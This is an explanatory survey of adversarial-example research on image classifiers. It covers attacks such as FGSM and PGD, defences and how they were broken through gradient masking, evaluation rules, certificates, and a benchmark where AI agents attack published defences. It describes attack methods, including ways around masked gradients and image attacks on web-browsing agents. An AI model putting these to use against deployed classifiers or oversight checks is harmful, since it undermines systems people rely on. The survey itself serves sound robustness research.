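# Adversarial examples: security problem or window on how neural networks generalize?

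## What adversarial examples are and the two reasons for studying them

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model err. Often it is a slightly altered copy of an input the model handled correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that an image-recognition network classified correctly and changed the pixel values by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can record. The network then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, although a person still sees a panda.

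Researchers give two reasons for studying such inputs. The first is security, because machine-learning models filter email, detect malicious software and recognize faces, and people who profit from fooling those systems will try to. The second is scientific. A network can do very well on ordinary test pictures and fail on copies that no person could tell apart from them, so it must have learned something other than what people see, and researchers want to know what. Security researchers and those studying how networks learn share a vocabulary and a small amount of mathematics.

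### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss, a measure of how badly its outputs fit the true labels.

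A perturbation is a second list of 3,072 numbers, added to the first. Researchers cap its size with a perturbation budget, written ε, and must say how they measure size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of that size would also let an attacker change three values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone.

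The budget is meant to keep the true label unchanged, and how well it does so depends on the norm. In the keynote lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared distances between MNIST handwritten digits. Under ℓ2, the closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, was 2.83 apart, while a 4 with harmless random noise added was 4.8 from the original. Under ℓ∞, the noisy 4 was closer to its original than the 4 was to the 9, so he recommended that norm for images. He added that neither norm is of much interest for malware, where the question is which changes to the code preserve its function.

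A model's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every change within the budget.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows the effect with simple arithmetic. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose it has 3,072 weights, each either +0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314.

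To lower the score, the attacker darkens each value whose weight is positive and brightens each value whose weight is negative, by the full 0.0314. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.00157, so all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 4.8. A picture that scored +2 now scores −2.8. When scores are converted into probabilities in the usual way, the classifier goes from assigning 88% probability to cat to assigning 94% to dog.

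If a coin flip decides the direction of each change instead, and the size stays the same, most contributions cancel. The sum of *n* random signs typically has a size of about √*n*, so the score moves by roughly 0.00157 × √3,072 ≈ 0.09, and the model still classifies the picture as a cat. The chosen change moves the score about 55 times as far as the random one. This ratio is √*n*, so it grows with the size of the picture, reaching about 388 at 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger photographs.

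Goodfellow and colleagues generalized this. With *n* inputs and an average weight size of *m*, the score can move by ε*mn*, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however large *n* becomes. They then argued that neural networks have the same weakness because they are too linear, whereas earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train.

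The account led to an attack that needs little computation, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss shows whether raising each pixel's value would raise the loss, and how steeply. The method moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, as the attacker of the linear classifier did. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a simple linear model had an error rate of 99.9% under this attack. A deeper network had an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

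The attack's success does not prove the explanation behind it. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a count of the linear pieces along the straight line from an input to its adversarial copy. If the linear explanation were strictly true, the input and its copy would lie in the same piece. They did not, which rules out the strict version, and the attack direction crossed markedly more pieces than a random direction. But the pieces along a line can have nearly the same slope, so the looser claim that small effects add up could still be true.

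### The attack as an optimization problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the attack the form that most later work uses. For a picture *x* with true label *y*, and a network with weights θ, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes the loss *L* as large as possible without leaving the budget:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

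For a linear classifier a single step solves this. A deep network's loss surface curves, so the gradient at the starting point soon goes out of date, and the standard attack takes many small steps. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent, since the loss goes up):

1. Start from a random point inside the budget around *x*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
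3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar loss values. Based on this evidence, they conjectured but did not prove that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They said that isolated higher peaks might exist.

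Robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may find more errors. On one MNIST network, an attack that took 40 steps from a single start left 93.2% of test digits correctly classified, but 100 steps from each of 20 starts left 89.3%.

### Training against the attack

If an attack is a maximization, a defence can be a minimization wrapped around it. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

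$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of training pictures against the current network, then updates the weights using the perturbed pictures instead of the originals. The next step attacks the updated network with a new batch. This can be expected to work because of Danskin's theorem, which shows that for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case point is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

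Before PGD, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had trained an MNIST network on one-step adversarial examples, which cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size, as a control, left the error at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise, roughly as expected from the linear arithmetic. But one-step training protects mostly against one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbation budgets, the network fits the narrow set of examples that the one-step method produces and has no resistance to PGD.

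Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step PGD with ε = 8/255, had an accuracy of 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so training against PGD lowered that accuracy by about eight points. Robustness also required a large enough network, because small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every input the same label.

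### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the gradient, so the attacker must have the network's weights. This is called the white-box setting. In the black-box setting the attacker lacks the model's internals, but the term is otherwise used inconsistently. In some papers the attacker can send unlimited queries and see the model's output probabilities, while in others the attacker has no contact with the model at all. Goodfellow asked researchers to specify which they mean.

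Black-box attacks are possible partly because of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to make adversarial examples, and sends them to the real target. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues measured transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) by splitting the MNIST training digits into two halves. They made adversarial digits for a network trained on one half and scaled the distortion up somewhat. These digits fooled a network trained on the other half 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. Without the scaling, the adversarial digits fooled the second network only 5.9% of the time.

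Attacking a network with examples made on another network is also weaker than attacking it with direct access. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy in the white-box test. Its accuracy was 64.2% against seven-step PGD examples made on an independently trained copy of itself, and 86.0% against those made on a network with ordinary training. A defence tested only with examples from other networks can therefore look much stronger than it is.

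### Two origins

The work on security began with spam. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, date it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could carry a spam message past a linear filter and leave it readable. The trick was to start with the words that had the largest weights, misspelling the incriminating ones and adding innocent ones. Defenders responded by spreading the weights more evenly, so that a spammer had to change more words. (Even weights are no help against the ℓ∞ attacker of the worked example, who may change everything a little. A defence suits a particular kind of attacker.)

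By 2013 some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Šrndić and Laskov got only 0.025% of their malicious PDF files past one, but their attack was suited to linear models. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked the nonlinear classifier directly by following its gradient. They first specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and ability to alter the file, which security researchers call a threat model. The detector counted keywords in a PDF's internal structure. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, while adding to it is easy, so they allowed only additions. The attack then lowered the detector's "malicious" score step by step, projecting back whenever it exceeded the permitted number of changes, which is essentially the PGD loop.

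Adding five to ten keywords to a malicious file was enough to evade a linear detector almost every time. Nonlinear detectors could also be evaded, but neural networks were harder to evade until the attack included an extra term that made files resemble legitimate ones. The networks' score surface was so flat in places that the gradient did not show which changes would help. An attacker who trained a substitute detector on just 100 files did nearly as well as one with full knowledge of the target. According to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), later researchers used the same formulation against detectors of other malicious programs and against image-recognition networks.

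Szegedy and colleagues approached the subject differently. Half of their 2013 paper is about whether single units inside a network carry meaning, and the other half is about how stable the network's output is. To test stability, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change to a picture that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected to see meaningful alterations to the background or the object's shape. The changes were nearly invisible, and the search succeeded for every sample on every network they tried. The paper doesn't mention an attacker in explaining why this matters. In closing, Szegedy and colleagues ask how a network that generalizes well can be confused by inputs indistinguishable from ordinary ones. They guess that adversarial inputs may be extremely improbable and yet lie close to almost every ordinary input, much as there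 are rational numbers close to every real number.

The 2014 paper on the linear explanation introduced the field's standard test, which sets a fixed ℓ∞ limit, ε, on the size of the perturbation. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues wrote that this was meant as a toy problem that was easy to score, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so this account is first-hand, though it came four years later. The 2014 paper itself justifies a small ε by the limited precision of image files. Goodfellow explained the appeal of the toy problem in a 2018 keynote. Testing a model on arbitrary inputs requires a person to label each one, which is slow and expensive, but if an input is close enough to a picture that already has a label, a program can copy the label. On this view,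 ε should be as large as it can be without changing the true class, whether or not people can see the perturbation.

### The security framing and the scientific framing

Studying adversarial examples as a security problem means asking whether someone with a motive can cause a harmful error in a system that people rely on, and whether a proposed defence would stop them. The evidence should be based on a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Tests should involve attackers who know the defence and adapt to it, but records of real attacks are the best evidence. Progress means that attacks fail more often or take more resources.

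In the talk *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, computer-security professor Evans (2018) defined an adversarial example for malware as a variant that the detector classifies as benign and that still does its damage. The variant need not resemble the original file in any other way, so the change need not be small. He objected that limiting the distance from the original restricts attackers unnaturally and treats all errors as equally valuable.

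Researchers who study adversarial examples for scientific reasons want to know what a network has learned that lets these inputs fool it, and why separately trained networks share the errors. They test explanations with controlled experiments, and make progress when an explanation predicts something new. The linear account drew attention this way, by leading to a one-step attack that then worked. Later research on non-robust features also drew attention by making new predictions. These features are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. The explanation doesn't depend on whether a criminal would ever use such a perturbation. In his keynote, Goodfellow compares the networks to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language.

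The two reasons for studying adversarial examples favour different measurements, even of the same model. Biggio and Roli point out that the smallest change that flips a label is a good measure of a model's sensitivity, which is what Szegedy and colleagues wanted to measure. A real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary and will use the whole perturbation budget to make the model confidently wrong. A security test should therefore maximize the model's confidence in the wrong label, and should plot accuracy against a growing budget instead of reporting it at a single ε.

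Many papers give both reasons. Mądry and colleagues open with autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection, then say that the errors also show that current models do not learn the underlying concepts robustly. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines adversarial examples by the attacker's intention and warns of doctored stop signs, then recommends studying them because they show simple algorithms behaving in ways their designers did not intend. Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that most defence papers cited security as a reason without describing a plausible attacker.

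The CIFAR-10 result above shows why the reason for studying adversarial examples matters. If every attack on the ordinary network succeeds, the adversarially trained network, which has lower clean accuracy, makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 15% of its inputs are attacks and the attackers keep to the ℓ∞ budget. Someone deciding whether to deploy it needs to know whether both conditions hold. They matter little to a scientist studying how networks generalize, for whom the eight-point loss in clean accuracy is itself something to explain.

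## Broken defences and the adoption of security-style testing

From 2015 onwards, researchers published many defences whose impressive robustness figures came from tests against weak attacks. Other researchers then built stronger attacks that lowered these figures, often to zero. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. In response to these failures, the field adopted testing rules from computer security and applied them even when researchers had no particular attacker in mind.

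### Defensive distillation

A classifier network computes a raw score for each class, and a final function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that divides the scores by a number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax. Defensive distillation has three steps:

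1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for every training picture, for example 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
3. Train a second network on those probabilities at the same temperature, then use it at temperature 1.

The softer labels were meant to stop the second network from fitting its training data too closely, and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples might lie. On one network, the success rate of an existing attack fell from 95% to under 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the gain to smaller gradients, which had shrunk by a factor of 10³⁰.

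But a network can have tiny gradients and still make the same errors. After training at temperature 100, the second network's scores are about 100 times larger than usual. With two classes whose scores differ by 5, the softmax gives the leading class a probability of 99.3%, and the slope of that probability with respect to the score difference is about 0.0066. Scaling the scores by 100 raises the difference to 500. The label stays the same, but the slope falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. An attack that follows the gradient then gets no direction from it, although the boundary between the classes has not moved.

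*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) reported a further success for the defence. The one-step fast gradient sign attack fooled an ordinary MNIST network 88% of the time and a distilled one less than 1.5% of the time. That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, modified the attack that distillation had originally stopped. They scaled the scores back down before computing gradients and made two smaller changes. The revised attack forced a chosen wrong label on 96.4% of digits, changing 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. The comparison was not quite fair, because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network, but there was no sign that distillation helped.

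In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced three stronger attacks, each using a different measure of the size of the change to an image. All three succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. Adversarial examples made on an unprotected network also fooled the distilled one if they made the unprotected network highly confident in the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner noted that distillation's failure was less surprising if the linear account was right, because softer labels reduce overfitting, which is not the cause of adversarial examples under that account.

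### Gradient masking

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines gradient masking as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to an attack. The gradient may be too small, too noisy or point in the wrong direction. A defender can cause this unintentionally and without noticing. CLEVER is a score that estimates how large a perturbation must be to fool a network. Masking interferes with the score in the same way as it interferes with an attack, so CLEVER can overestimate this size and is not a true lower bound.

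In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested how common the problem was. They took nine papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018 and that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, which had three sources:

- Some defences contained a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. The attackers ran the defence normally but used a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient.
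- Others added randomness, so that a gradient computed for one random draw was misleading for the next. Averaging over many draws solved this.
- Others passed the picture through a very long computation, in which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. The attackers reformulated the search so that the gradient no longer had to travel through it.

The new attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. For five setups, the papers' own figures compare with the new ones as follows. (ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.)

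| Defence | Pictures | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Strongest of several input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

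The designers of thermometer encoding accepted the explanation that networks are fooled because they are too linear. They tried to break the linearity by turning each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The attack results gave no evidence that this made the network more robust. Adversarial training alone kept about 47% accuracy under the same limit on perturbation size, but adding thermometer encoding lowered this to 30%, because the combined network was trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that one.

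Adversarial training survived the re-evaluation. Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network meaningfully below the reported figure. A related method also survived, but its reported accuracy was only about 16%, at half the perturbation budget. One of the seven methods that failed was designed to characterize and detect adversarial inputs, and its inventors had not intended it as a defence.

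### Warning signs in an evaluation

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a reader suspect masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
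- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

Researchers use the term *hardness inversion* for the general pattern in which a defence appears more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. This cannot be a real property of the defence, because the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one. Likewise, an attacker who will accept any wrong label should never do worse than one who needs a particular wrong label.

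Before anyone else attacked the thermometer defence, the paper's own results showed a white-box attack doing worse than a transferred one. The white-box attack left 80% of pictures correctly classified, while adversarial examples carried over from another network left only 67%. A reader who knew that a white-box attack should be at least as strong as a transferred one could have seen that the 80% was too high.

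These signs catch many faulty evaluations, but running the standard attack with more steps may not reveal the problem. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks that had no rounding or similar step, so their gradients should have been usable. PGD with 50 steps from each of five starting points lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points, but an attack that worked around the masking succeeded almost 100% of the time.

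### Rules borrowed from security

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) set out rules for testing defences. Carlini and Athalye wrote it with seven colleagues, including Goodfellow, Mądry and Papernot, whose distillation defence Carlini had broken.

A paper that proposes a defence must state a threat model, and attacks that test its claims must stay within that model. If the claim is robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an ℓ∞ adversarial example may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

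Researchers testing a defence must assume that the attacker knows how it works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883 and underlies modern cryptography. A defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

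The defence's inventors must then try to break it with adaptive attacks, which are designed against that particular defence. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because the attacks' designers tuned those settings to earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues also asked researchers to publish their code and trained models, because Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long re-implementing the ICLR defences as testing them. Carlini's group warned that a useless defence could pass every item on its checklist of common mistakes, and that some of the strongest defences, including Mądry's, fail at least one.

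The guidelines give three reasons for studying robustness, only one of which concerns attackers. The second is worst-case reliability. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but a deliberate search may find it. The third is to measure progress towards human abilities, since networks that outperform people on ordinary pictures can do no better than random guessing under attack.

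Carlini and colleagues apply the same rules to all three purposes. They argue that for any of them, a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. All three also require knowing how badly the model can fail, so testers should imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as long as necessary.

These tests assume an attacker unlike any real criminal. Someone protecting a working system may be satisfied if an attack becomes too expensive to be worthwhile, but Athalye and colleagues would not count a defence as more robust merely because fooling it takes ten seconds instead of one. The usual ℓp limit on the size of changes doesn't match any obvious real-world attacker either. Carlini and colleagues call the ℓp threat model "highly limited", and they doubt that many people have a financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs.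 They defend the threat model by arguing that a network that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

Failing the test is evidence that a system is insecure, but passing it does not show that the system is safe. The strict rules are easier to justify for scientific work. A researcher may want to know whether a training method has made a network rely on the features that people use. If the method has only hidden the network's errors, the researcher will draw the wrong conclusion, even if nobody would ever exploit those errors.

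### Adaptive tests that were too weak

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, although almost all of these had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

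Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Many of the original testers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering how their own defence differed. Others had chosen a poor objective for the attack, maximizing a quantity that could be large while the classifier was still right, so the attack could fail even if it found the maximum. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and stayed as close as possible to plain gradient descent. As with thermometer encoding, several defences that included adversarial training were weaker than adversarial training alone.

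The "*k*-winners-take-all" defence relied entirely on masking. It keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so that a tiny change in the picture makes the output jump. Its inventors wanted these jumps to destroy the gradient, an effect that Athalye and colleagues had listed as a fault two years earlier.

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all thirteen failed can't be used to estimate how many published defences fail. They reported on every defence they selected. They gave the defences' inventors the chance to check the results, and all but one of the teams agreed that the attacks worked. They also left open whether some of the ideas could help in another form. Their main conclusion was that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated", since each defence needs its own analysis.

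### Proofs in place of attacks

A mathematical proof of robustness, called a certificate, could end the cycle of broken defences. It guarantees that no change smaller than a stated radius will alter the model's answer on a given input, and no later attack can overturn that guarantee. Some methods compute the range of values that each layer could produce for all permitted inputs, then check whether any of those values would change the label. This takes a lot of computation and memory, and for large networks the ranges must be approximate.

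Randomized smoothing works with almost any network. It makes many copies of the picture, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and lets the network classify them all. The class with the most votes is the answer. If an attacker shifts the picture slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote shares cannot change much. The certified ℓ2 radius is

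$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where *p*₁ is a lower bound on the winner's share, *p*₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. In the worst case, a shift of size *r* lowers the winner by *r*/σ standard deviations and raises the runner-up by the same amount. The formula gives the shift at which they could meet.

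Suppose σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1. The two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so *r* = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. No ℓ2 change smaller than 0.64 can alter the answer, except for a small chance of error because the vote shares are estimates. If an attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each value moves by about 3 of the 255 brightness steps. The usual ℓ∞ budget allows 8, so this certificate would not cover the standard test. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where they were available, but found that the best unproven defences were often estimated to be orders of magnitude more robust. They added that a proof covers only the pictures checked, not the next one a system will receive.

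Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, object that people misread what a certificate guarantees. It measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and does not show that the current label is right. If a correctly classified picture has a radius of 0.64, an attacker who can move it by 0.5 will fail, but one who can move it by 2 may push it well inside the region of a wrong class, where the altered picture can have a certificate of its own. A defender who sees only the altered picture cannot tell from its certificate that anyone has tampered with it. Cullen and colleagues also describe a classifier that gives every input the same label with a share of 0.75, which makes it useless even though it can certify every input.

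They add that attackers can use published certificates to guide their search, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Attackers can also choose changes that the certificate does not measure well, such as rotating the picture. They think the biggest danger is that organizations will neglect other protections because they trust the word "guarantee".

Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that partial protection is still an improvement, but expect the false confidence to outweigh it. Another reply is that certificates are for now a tool for specialists, who can be expected to understand the limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that specialists also need clear explanations, and that non-specialists will eventually rely on the results. Their objection does not undermine the mathematics and rests largely on a prediction about how users will behave. On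 a test set with known labels, researchers can count the pictures that are both correct and certified, which reveals the failure of a constant classifier, one that gives every picture the same label. That count gives scientists a reliable fact about the network, but a company receiving unlabelled pictures from strangers cannot make it.

### Re-evaluations up to 2026

The cycle has continued with recent defences, many of which purify the input. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in many steps, cleans the picture before it reaches the classifier. Computing an exact gradient through all those steps takes a lot of memory, so testers have been tempted to approximate it. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, overestimated the robustness of such defences because their gradients were masked. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient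 Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) shows how to compute the exact gradient with limited memory.

Standard tests can fail even when a defence has usable gradients. Some defences give the network extra "dummy" classes. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), an ordinary attack pushes the picture into a dummy class, which counts as a success but does the defender no harm. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) re-examines a defence against attackers who can only query a model and read its scores. The defence's inventors had claimed that one version resisted adaptive attacks, but a simple new attack cut that version's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%.

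Some recent papers publish adaptive attacks on their own defences. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) proposes a defence for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The defended model's accuracy under attack fell from 39.6% to 27.2% when the attack was also designed to evade the defence's detector, compared with 0.3% for the undefended model. Focusing the attack more on evasion weakened it, and accuracy rose to 34.7%. The 27.2% figure is an upper bound on the defended model's accuracy under attack, since a stronger attack might lower it further.

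The attacker in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) has an obvious motive, unlike in most of this work. AI agents look at web-shop pages, and whoever supplies a page's content can alter its pictures. When the pictures were compressed as a defence, accuracy was 40.0% if the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3% if the attacker did. Adding noise instead gave 39.6% and 12.1%. The samples were small, with only 60 pages in the test where the attacker knew the defence, but the drop for compression is too large to be chance. It is realistic here to assume that the attacker knows the defence, because a supplier could learn which one an agent uses.

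Research on privacy has repeated the mistake of testing defences poorly. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct a model's training pictures, and several defences changed the gradients that the attacks followed. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that these defences can seem private because they were poorly tested, much as defences against adversarial images seemed robust.

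Adversarial training still works, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the method becomes harder with larger models, protects only against the kind of change used in training, and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. According to the paper, no known defence is good enough for deployed systems that handle both pictures and text.

### AI agents as attackers

Breaking a published defence takes skill, but the result is easy to check by running the classifier on the altered pictures and counting the errors. This makes it a convenient test of AI agents. AutoAdvExBench gives an agent a defence's code, and optionally its paper, along with 1,000 pictures and a perturbation budget. The agent succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half of what it is on unaltered pictures.

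To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched about 612,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. They could run defences from only 46 papers, mostly because the others depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. Those 46 papers yielded 51 working implementations. The 2019 guidelines had asked researchers to publish code, but doing so did not keep most of these defences testable. The benchmark also includes 24 defences rewritten as simple exercises for a self-study course.

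The conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues' *AutoAdvExBench*, added newer models and an ensemble of agents. Combined with the earlier scores, its results for Anthropic's Claude models are:

| Agent | Exercise defences broken | Real-world defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

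The gap between the columns comes largely from messy code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get 20 of the 51 real-world defences into a form it could attack, and no model in the first round broke any of the 16 written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow. The agents also had trouble understanding the defences. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never correctly identified a fix, and giving the agents a published attack on the defence did not help much. According to the benchmark paper, a success on its version of a defence does not conclusively refute the original.

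These scores are from 2025 and are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that an AI agent invented algorithms for attacking language models, and that these significantly outperformed all existing attacks. Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated no longer holds in general, even though the published agents failed against most of the real-world image defences they attacked.

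## A 2018 challenge to the field's security claims

Researchers can use the testing rules borrowed from computer security to check a defence against a stated attacker, but not to establish whether any such attacker exists. In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues examined the literature with that question in mind and concluded that most defence papers had studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Four of the five researchers, including Ian Goodfellow, worked at Google.

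They criticized only papers that cite security as their purpose and then defend against small changes to inputs the model already handles correctly. They exempted studies of generalization or biological vision, along with older security research on spam, malware and network intrusion. Well over fifty defence papers followed the same "standard rules", often without stating them. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random picture from the data and may add any perturbation whose ℓp norm is at most ε.

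### Five kinds of attacker freedom

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to specify more about the attacker, including whether the attacker or the defender moves first. An attacker who must commit to a method first gives the defender samples to train on, which makes defence much easier. Some papers on detecting adversarial inputs did not specify the order they assumed. Clearer rules might have prevented part of the cycle of broken defences.

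Most of their taxonomy concerns what the attacker may submit. This depends on who chooses the starting input and on what the attacker has to preserve:

| Kind of input | Who chooses the starting point | What limits the attacker | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Chance | No person can tell the result from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Chance | The content must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
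| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | A person must take it for a genuine input | Entering a guarded area despite a face-recognition ban |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker | It must carry a certain payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

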